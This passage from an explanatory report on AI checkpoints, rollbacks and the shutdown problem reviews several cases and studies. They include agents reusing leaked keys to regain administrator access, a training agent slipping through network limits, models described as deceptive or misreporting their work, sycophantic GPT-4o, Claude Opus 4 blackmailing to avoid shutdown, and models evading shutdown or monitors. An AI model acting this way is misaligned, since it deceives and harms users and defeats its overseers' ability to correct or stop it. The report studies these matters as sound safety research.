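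| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the agreed scope |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | Outside the agreed scope |

METR checked how complete the transcripts were by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the gaps came from container resets, which return an agent to an earlier state and delete the recent part of its transcript. Messages on the board survived because it was outside the part of the system that a reset restores. Supervisors who want to investigate an agent later should therefore store its log where a restore can't overwrite it.

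Replays could help answer whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to cover this question, as well as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. But METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI kept the saved weights in restricted storage, so replays may still be possible. Restricting access to the model reduces the risk of further harm, but it also prevents experiments that might explain what went wrong. One compromise would be to let a few investigators run it in a sealed environment.

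The volume of records was another obstacle. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made several errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts on their first two visits and didn't get a nearly complete set until the third. Their findings therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation.

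### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on stopping systems, keeping logs and preserving evidence, but these apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, a provider that reports a serious incident must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

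A checkpoint could help a company comply with these articles, though none of them requires one. For the database agent, a safe halt may mean finishing the current operation and then saving. A log can show which records changed, but an agent can't resume from it unless it contains everything the agent needs. Article 73 gives the company another reason to save the faulty state before restoring an earlier one, since overwriting it after a serious incident could destroy evidence.

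The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 14. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, according to the paper, but they are high-risk only if they are part of certain regulated products or work in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that maintains a customer database would probably not be high-risk. The rules would probably not have covered OpenAI's July tests either, because the main model was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

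### Privacy, storage and false confidence

Keeping more saved state gives a company more data to protect. A checkpoint of the database agent may contain customers' names, addresses and payment details. If a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the company has to find the copies in old checkpoints too, or a later restore could bring the data back. Saved files can also contain access keys. OpenAI describes how, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

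Storage can also become expensive. The July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each took 1,000 actions, and each save took the 14 MB that Akewar and Ranjan measured, the checkpoints would fill 280 terabytes. Even with incremental saves, the company would have to decide how long to keep the checkpoints. The earliest related activity that OpenAI describes was on 8 May, 73 days before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that deleted its records after a month would by then have lost those from 8 May.

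Checkpoints may also make supervisors too confident. A supervisor who forgets that some actions are irreversible may let an agent run for too long. In the earlier example, the checkpoint lowered the threshold for stopping the agent from 9% to 0.4%, assuming a mistake would still take 40 hours to repair. If the employee wrongly believes that a restore would cut the repair time to one hour, the threshold rises to about 14%, and they would wait for stronger evidence than if they had no checkpoint. Epperson and colleagues recommend that developers monitor irreversible actions, check them in advance or restrict them.

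## Can a model that has gone wrong be returned to an earlier version?

Restoring the database agent doesn't change its weights, so it may make the same mistake in its next job. Only the model's developer can return to an earlier set of weights. Developers do this after a release by putting the previous version back into service, and during training by restarting from an earlier point.

### Checkpoints of weights

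Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training for the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

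Developers save checkpoints throughout training, partly because hardware often fails during long runs. To continue training exactly as before, they need the weights as well as the run's position in the training data and the running averages that the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each adjustment, keeps for every weight. If a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, the weights take up 200 GB. Adam, a common optimizer, typically works with three four-byte numbers per weight (two averages and a more precise copy of the weight), so a full training checkpoint takes up about 1.2 TB.

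To put an older version back into service, a developer needs only its weights and the settings that went with them. The developer loads the old weights onto servers and redirects users' requests to those servers. This works only if the developer has kept the old version, as Anthropic has promised to do with models it retires.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

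By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) as the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The tests before the release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' ratings, which it later called the wrong decision. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together caused the problem. One of them rewarded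 the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI knew which version to restore because the fault had arrived with a particular update. But restoring it could not take back advice that people had already read or acted on, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback also left old conversations unchanged, because they are stored separately from the weights. If a user reopened one from that weekend, the restored model would process the flattering replies as part of its context and might continue in the same tone. The rollback presumably also removed the update's improvements, such as its newer data.

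The older version of GPT-4o wasn't free of sycophancy either. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time before the update, and after the rollback it planned further changes to its training methods and system prompts. Without them, the next update could have had the same problem.

### Rewinding the training

A fault that develops during training isn't tied to a particular release, so developers may not know how far back to go. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent that OpenAI was training without internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the training software had rewarded the agent for answers it got from the chatbot, later weights would reflect some of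 what it learned from those rewards, and OpenAI would have to return to a checkpoint from before the first one. Pausing the run and resuming it from the latest checkpoint would not remove what the agent had learned.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by a researcher at the company, builds a safety plan around such returns. It concerns future models that match human experts in at least some important fields. Any of these might turn out misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The name comes from bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball on course. The plan works as follows:

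1. The developer fine-tunes a base model and audits it at several points. The audits combine many methods, such as examining the model's internal computations and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
2. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause.
3. The developer rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes it and trains again.
4. This repeats until the audits find no more warning signs. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes the plan.
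5. After the release, monitoring continues, and a serious warning sign sends the developer back to step 2.

Saved checkpoints help with the second step too, because researchers can run the same test on several of them to find when a behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, six tests are enough to search 64 checkpoints, since each test halves the range. The training tasks and data from that period are then the most likely causes. Sometimes the fix is simply to remove a batch of badly labelled data. Anthropic found signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of solving it) in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7. Adjusting the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

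A developer could also keep the faulty model and train it further until the behaviour disappears. This avoids repeating expensive work, but the extra training might stop the visible behaviour without removing its cause. For example, a model that has learned to hide its mistakes might learn to hide them only when it doesn't expect a check. Returning to an earlier version removes whatever the later training put into the weights, although it can't remove a fault already in the base model.

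The case for the plan rests on four claims. Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model. Existing methods can probably produce an aligned one under good conditions. Researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict which attempts will succeed, but they can probably detect a dangerous model before it causes irreparable harm. If all this is true, trial and error with good tests is a reasonable approach, even though it won't produce highly confident arguments for safety. The most doubtful step is concluding that a model is aligned because an audit found no problems.

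### How much does a clean audit prove?

The plan's main weakness is that a developer who retries until a model passes the audit also selects for faults the audit misses. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audit catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 misaligned models and 475 good ones pass, so 9.5% of the accepted models are misaligned. This share is much higher when good models are rare. If 90% of attempts are misaligned, 90 misaligned models and 95 good ones pass, so 48.6% of the accepted models are misaligned.

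In general, if *m* is the share of attempts that are misaligned, *d* the share of those that the audit catches and *f* the share of good models that it wrongly rejects, then

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)(1-f)}.$$

If attempts are independent and these rates are known, a model that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be misaligned as one that passes on the first. But real attempts share a base model, much of their data and the developer's habits, and nobody knows *m* in advance. Suppose the developer thinks that 50% and 90% are equally likely values of *m*. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is about 20%. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is about 42%, because the failures suggest that most attempts go wrong.

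Attempts also depend on each other because the developer changes the training after each failure. This change lowers *m* if it removes the cause of the fault, but lowers *d* if it only makes the fault harder to see. The table shows how much this matters when wrongful rejections are fixed at 5%.

| Attempts that are misaligned | Misaligned models that the audit catches | Accepted models that are misaligned |
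|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.5% |

In the last row, the audit is much weaker, yet the accepted models are still safer than in the first row because training has improved by more than the audit has weakened. But the developer cannot tell the rows apart, because in each one it sees a model that passes.

### The reply: more and different audits

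Anthropic's essay acknowledges this selection pressure and argues that its severity depends on how good and varied the audits are. With excellent versions of all the methods it proposes, a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the audits much. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. The essay cautions that nobody can be very confident of these estimates, which also depend on how likely misalignment was to begin with. If many attempts are needed, it recommends adding new kinds of audit late in the process, since the developer will not have used them to choose earlier fixes.

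Using a variety of methods helps a great deal if they fail independently. Six methods that each catch half of all misaligned models would together miss one in 64. If they still wrongly rejected 5% of good models overall, the share of misaligned models among those accepted would fall from 48.6% to about 13%, even if 90% of attempts produced misaligned models.

But the methods may share a weakness, since a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in every behavioural test. Six such tests would then provide little more evidence than one. The essay's answer is that a model would have to evade very different methods at once, hiding its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal computations. To test this, researchers who know all the audits would build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. If it passed, the developer would know that the audits were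 inadequate, but catching it would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways that the researchers didn't try.

The essay itself sets two limits on this reply. When a warning sign suggests that the audits no longer work, the developer should not simply retrain and carry on. Models that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of.

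### What happens to a version that fails?

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe and described its own actions inaccurately. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays reports by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 was less inclined to avoid difficult work. Mint explains that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within what it was authorised to do.

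GPT-6, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, had done well on a similar point. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it never went beyond its authorised target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. A newer version can therefore lose good behaviour that an older one had. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so its customers could stay on GPT-6 and no rollback was needed.

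A developer can delete a failed version, keep it for research, train it further or go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. It does not say whether OpenAI continued from GPT-6.1's weights or started again from a base model shared by both versions. Only starting again from the base model would discard what GPT-6.1 learned in post-training.

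Retraining may also be quick. A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, claims that most of GPT-6.1's training could take place within a week. If this is right, a developer could audit and retrain a model many times a year. The developer would then lose less time by rewinding a faulty model, but could also more easily keep retraining until a version passes the audits.

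OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the problems that held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that the similar scores may conceal a decline, since tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them.

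Repeated attempts may have selected for models that evade the tests, which would explain these changes, but greater general ability could explain them equally well. The comparisons are also with GPT-6, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. If OpenAI has kept GPT-6.1's weights, it can test its audits on them. If an audit fails to flag GPT-6.1, whose faults are known, it provides little reassurance when it finds nothing wrong with a later model.

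## Does the prospect of being restored make an AI accept being stopped?

Developers can rewind or withdraw a faulty model only if it doesn't prevent them from stopping it. Current models could rarely prevent this, but AI alignment researchers have long expected that more capable ones might try. A saved copy could weaken the motive to resist, because an AI that expects to run again loses less by being stopped.

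### The shutdown problem

In alignment research, the shutdown problem is the task of building an AI that willingly suspends itself to disk when someone presses a button. The AI must also do this safely. For example, it must not leave a hidden copy running to finish the job, or seize resources to make sure that nobody ever switches it back on.

Getting an AI to accept being stopped is hard because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it has a reason to disable its off switch first, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

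Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple version in which an AI acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. They set five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
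5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement matters because an AI that gained from a shutdown might do something alarming on purpose to provoke one. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100 points to the AI and that there is a 30% chance of a press. The AI can deceive its programmers, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes effort and lowers the value of the finished task to 95. The AI's best choice then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down after a press:

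| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 130 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The AI leaves the button alone only in the middle row. Soares and colleagues therefore consider making a shutdown exactly as valuable to the AI as the best result without one, so that the AI is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But an indifferent AI may also have no reason to repair a broken button. They knew of no design that met all five requirements.

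### What a reversible halt changes

A believable promise of restoration also improves the outcome an AI expects after someone presses its stop button, but it changes the AI's circumstances instead of its goals. If the AI expects to resume a minute later, unchanged and with its work intact, it loses almost nothing by being stopped.

Longer or less certain interruptions cost it more. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its supervisors will restore it unchanged, and *d* the share of its goal that it could still achieve after the delay. Let *s* be the probability that it would succeed if it resisted. Assume that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, because the supervisors delete or retrain it. An agent that maximises expected value then does better by stopping if

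$$qd > s.$$

If the full goal is worth 100 points and resistance succeeds 60% of the time, resisting is worth 60 points. The value of stopping depends on what the agent expects to happen next:

| Expected result of stopping | *q* | *d* | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | – | 0 | Resist |
| Restoration within an hour | 0.95 | 0.98 | 93.1 | Stop |
| An even chance of retraining with new goals | 0.5 | 0.98 | 49 | Resist |
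| Restoration after the main deadline has passed | 0.95 | 0.2 | 19 | Resist |

In the third row, retraining counts as a total loss, which is too pessimistic if the change is small. The agent's capability also matters, because an agent that could resist successfully 95% of the time would do slightly better by resisting even in the second row. The promise of restoration therefore works best on agents that are unlikely to resist successfully.

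A promise of restoration also suits some interruptions better than others. A company can honestly promise to restore its database agent unchanged after pausing it for maintenance, but a company that stops an agent because the agent's goals are wrong usually intends to change them, and would have to say so to be honest. The company could keep the old version in storage, but a copy that never runs does little for an agent that wants something to happen in the world. Storage helps only if the agent values its own continuation, and such an agent might also request saves in order to persist.

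An AI may resist being stopped even if it is certain to be restarted immediately. Conitzer cites experiments in which curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying in video games, although death only sent them back to the start. These agents earned rewards for encountering new things, and they already knew the start of the game well. An agent restored to an old checkpoint could similarly lose something it values, such as its progress or what it has learned since.

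### Designs that don't need a promise

Some researchers instead try to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer collecting ten coins in an hour to collecting five in the same time, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

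Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers measured their neutrality between the possible lengths *l* as

$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l).$$

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents scored close to 1 and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

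Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent much less useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. A perfectly neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have collected 100 every time. People often want an agent to keep working because more work gives a better result.

Restoration may also complicate this design. A permanent shutdown makes the run shorter, so the agent has no preference about it. But if the agent resumes after a pause and stops at the originally planned time, the interrupted run may count as the same length as an uninterrupted one. The agent could then prefer to avoid the pause. Designers would have to decide whether time in storage counts towards a run's length.

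*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The developers put a barrier between the AI and its off switch, and offer access in exchange for useful work. For instance, they might lock the switch in a digital safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI became dangerously good at hacking, it would open the safe and switch itself off. Conitzer's version puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch just outside the weaker inner one, and gives it useful work as a secondary goal.

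Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, which is the danger behind the third requirement. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would then be off, and the developers could start again with another. Conitzer warns that an AI might first change the world to make sure its shutdown succeeds, or create other AIs to guard against failure. Its operators might also restart it with a stronger barrier each time it got out, until the barrier no longer gave any warning.

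Checkpoints make it harder to rely on AIs that seek their own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI that seeks only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. The risk is greatest if it has another goal to return to, as any agent that expects to be restored would. An AI that seeks a permanent shutdown might instead have a reason to destroy its checkpoints, because each one could be used to restart it.

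In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in all of a broad class of settings that include an off switch and a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward. He proposes using five separate reward functions in a strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last. No gain on the task can then outweigh deference, so the agent needs no compensation for stopping. His guarantees allow for small errors in what the agent learns, but developers would still have to teach it all five reward functions accurately.

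An agent could also treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that it has probably overlooked some harm. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would therefore often stop willingly, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. But Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction might start drugging them and treat their protests as information about which drugs work best. It would still resist being turned off, because its programmers had made a mistake in how it learns what people want. So this approach depends on the agent interpreting requests correctly, which a faulty agent may not do.

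### The case for keeping every model

If none of these designs works in time, developers may have to deal with a misaligned AI whose goals they can't change. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, an essay on an online forum, argues that they should at least keep a copy. Suppose a misaligned AI can either try to escape or help researchers develop methods that will eventually expose it. If the researchers delete every misaligned AI they find, an AI that helps them is certain to be deleted, so even a risky escape looks better. If they store it instead, they can reward it later for its help.

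The reward could be small compared with what people would gain, because some AIs might get nearly everything they want from modest resources. For example, if an AI cared only about the images that reach its sensors, people could give it a pleasant simulated world on a few protected computers. It would gain little more from taking over the planet, so it might prefer a secure offer to a risky attempt at escape.

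The developers also don't need to decide on the reward immediately. With better tools and more time, people could work out how dangerous the AI was and how much it gave up by cooperating. According to the essay, people would probably keep their side of the bargain, partly because they would enjoy having such creatures around and because a reputation for rewarding cooperation is useful.

Four of the assumptions are especially uncertain: that early misaligned AIs would be satisfied with modest resources, that they would regard a later restart from a copy as a continuation of themselves, that attempts to escape would sometimes fail, and that there would be no reliable way to detect misalignment directly. If each assumption had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 6%. The essay also describes the combined probability as small,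 but recommends storage anyway because it costs almost nothing.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also give a moral reason for saving copies. If some AIs have interests that matter, people may owe them compensation for the restrictions that safety requires, but giving a misaligned AI what it wants may be unwise during a dangerous period. Saved copies would let people keep the restrictions now and compensate the AIs later. Bostrom and Shulman present these ideas tentatively and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of an AI's running costs on storage.

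Later proposals for deals with misaligned AIs also use stored weights. A company might offer an AI a payment, held by an independent foundation, if it admits that it is misaligned or helps make later models safe. The company would keep the weights and records so that future investigators could check whether the AI had honored the deal. The best candidates for such deals are early AIs that have little chance of taking control themselves and expect a successor with different goals to replace them soon.

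The offer works better if the reward depends on the AI's conduct. In the earlier example, stopping was worth 93.1 points if the agent expected its supervisors to restore it within an hour. Now suppose they would restore it just as soon after a failed attempt to resist. Resisting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 93.1 \approx 97.2,$$

so the agent does slightly better by resisting. The promise has still reduced the gain from resisting from 60 points to about 4, and a small risk or effort could outweigh that. The essay's policy avoids the problem by storing every AI but rewarding only those that cooperated.

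### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025 Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models in significant internal use, and it doesn't depend on how a model behaves.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have interests, which the company called its most speculative reason. The fourth was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also trains models to respond better in such situations, but it thinks making the real situation less troubling for them is useful too.

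Anthropic interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and records any preferences the model expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who valued particular models, and the company took steps on both requests.

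Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use it in the Claude app, and others can request access for their own software. In its interview the model wrote that it was "at peace" with its retirement and asked for a place to share its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

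Opus 3's case is weak evidence that preservation makes models accept retirement. Anthropic notes that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. Opus 3 also remained in use, so its case doesn't show how a model responds to the prospect of indefinite storage. Anthropic has not promised the same treatment to every later model.

### Objections to keeping copies

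A stored model could still be dangerous. Someone could steal its weights, and one reader of *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* points out that a stored copy makes escape easier. The AI could build a second AI that takes control and then releases the original from the archive. Another hostile AI might offer to free stored models in exchange for their help. Deletion prevents all of this if no other copies exist.

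The essay's answer is an archive that can receive data but can't send large amounts over the network. OpenAI took a similar approach when it encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face break-in and moved it to restricted storage. These measures protect weights well against remote theft, but somebody has to hold the keys, and future managers might restore a dangerous model without good reason. A promise to preserve a model should therefore set no deadline for running it again, although without a deadline the promise is worth less to an AI that wants to run again.

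Another worry is that developers would be giving in to threats. If a company changes its policy because its models resorted to blackmail in tests, later models may learn from published accounts that blackmail works. Those who favour deals reply that paying a kidnapper encourages kidnapping, whereas a misaligned AI didn't become misaligned to get a deal. This only partly answers the objection, because an AI could still exaggerate its resistance to get a better offer. A policy of preserving every model avoids that problem, since no model gets more by resisting. Anthropic has such a policy, and its other reasons for it would justify storage even if no model had ever resisted.

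The promise must also be believable. Researchers often tell models false stories about imminent shutdowns to test them, and some train models on invented facts. A model that has learned about these practices has good reason to doubt a promise of restoration. Companies can also fail, and Anthropic's commitment lasts only as long as the company exists. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* proposes that surviving companies take over the archives of those that close. Developers could build trust by keeping small promises to models now, as Anthropic did with the newsletter.

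Even if a company keeps its promise, saving only the weights may not be enough, because they don't include the context and files an agent needs to continue its job. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to save the full state of each running system when it ends. If that costs too much, they would keep enough data to reconstruct the state exactly, including the training data, the random numbers and the users' inputs.

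How much this matters depends on where the agent's goals come from. Saved weights preserve a tendency learned in training, but not a goal that came from a user's instructions. To preserve that goal, the company would also have to save the agent's context. Even a long context takes up only a few megabytes as text, so storage is cheap, but the company would have to keep users' private conversations indefinitely. It could more easily save the full state of a few agents that had shown signs of resisting being stopped.

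Preservation may not be good for the AI, because if AIs can suffer, a future owner could mistreat a stored copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison and abuse digital minds on private computers, where others wouldn't see it. Anyone who keeps copies for the models' benefit would also need rules about who may run them and for what purpose.

### What shutdown tests have found

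In the best-known test, Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a wider study of such behaviour, also used the scenario. Summarising its fictional tests, Anthropic reports that the model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival and took harmful actions when it had no other options.

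Anthropic also found that Opus 4 argued for its continued existence especially when its replacement would not share its values. Preserving its weights would not remove that objection, because the replacement would still be in use. If concern about values drives this behaviour, a promise about the successor's values might matter more than a promise to store the old model's weights. But the finding comes from a few invented scenarios, so it may not hold for real retirements.

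Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after they said that this instruction took priority over everything else.

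These models may simply have been trying to finish the problems, as their instructions required. A follow-up with three models by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supports this. None of the models resisted when they were told exactly how to comply, or when they were told that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. They accepted permanent shutdown without any promise of restoration, which suggests that clear instructions mattered more in this test than the prospect of survival.

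Thorstad concludes that such results don't show how a model would behave if its actions threatened a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a formal argument that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. It argues that training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can infer little about a particular agent from what most possible goals favour.

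In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models in more varied settings. They inserted requests to stop, in six wordings and at ten points, into recordings of agents at work, and gave the models a way to check that the requests were genuine. They ran 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

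On the programming tasks, 14% of the non-compliant responses mentioned that the work was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its repair. A promise to let the agent finish later could address this reason for not complying. Models complied most often when they were told that the task itself had been cancelled, which fits the idea that many of them resist in order to finish the job.

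A promise of restoration would help less with other reasons for not complying. On the command-line tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and an unusual promise might make it seem more suspicious. Being able to check the source would help a model accept real orders and reject false ones. In a separate test without a way to verify requests, Biyani and colleagues planted a false order to stop in the files and data that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. A model that stops for anyone would give attackers an easy way to disable it. The reasons models state may also not be what drives them, and another model sorted those reasons into categories and may have misclassified some.

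None of these experiments compared a promise of restoration with a threat of deletion. The six requests in *ShutdownMod* don't mention whether the agent will run again, and the DeepMind researchers tested the threat of erasure but not a promise to restore. The experiments therefore can't show whether a commitment like Anthropic's makes models more willing to stop.

*ShutdownMod* could be adapted to find out. Researchers could send the same verified request in four versions, telling the agent that it will resume unchanged in an hour, resume after retraining, stay in storage indefinitely or be deleted. If 3.6% of agents resisted in one version and 1.8% in another, about 1,270 independent runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Runs based on the same task resemble each other, so the researchers would need more, but Biyani and colleagues already ran 21,000 on each set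 of tasks. Getting the models to believe the promise would be harder, and the researchers would have to keep it if they wanted later models to believe it too.

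## Will an agent ask for a save when it is itself the source of the risk?

An agent that accepts being stopped may still never ask for a checkpoint. It only has to go along with someone else's decision to accept a stop, but to request a useful save it has to take the initiative before any harm has happened, because its own next step is dangerous. Whether it does so depends on why that step is dangerous.

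### Four explanations for the same mistake

Suppose the company gives its database agent a save tool. At 10:19 the agent is about to mark 4,000 active accounts as closed. There are four possible explanations:

1. The agent sees the risk. Its reasoning notes that the rule for inactive customers is unclear, but it plans to go ahead anyway.
2. The agent is making a mistake without noticing. It has misread the rule and has no doubts about it.
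3. Somebody else is steering the agent. An attacker has hidden a sentence in a customer's record saying that accounts without a recent order must be closed, and the agent treats it as an instruction from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
4. The agent wants the outcome. Perhaps training rewarded it for shortening lists of open cases, and closing accounts does that. "Wants" here means only that the agent's actions aim at the outcome, even against its instructions.

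The command that reaches the database may be identical in all four cases.

### When is it worth asking?

An agent that weighs costs and benefits will ask for a save if

$$pL + b > c.$$

Here *p* is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that somebody will use the checkpoint. *L* is the loss that a restore would avert, measured by the agent's own values. *b* is whatever the agent gains from being saved even if nobody uses the copy, and *c* is the cost of asking, such as a delay. With some invented values, the four explanations lead to these results:

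| The agent | *p* | *L* | *b* | *c* | *pL* + *b* | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk | 0.2 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 12 | Yes |
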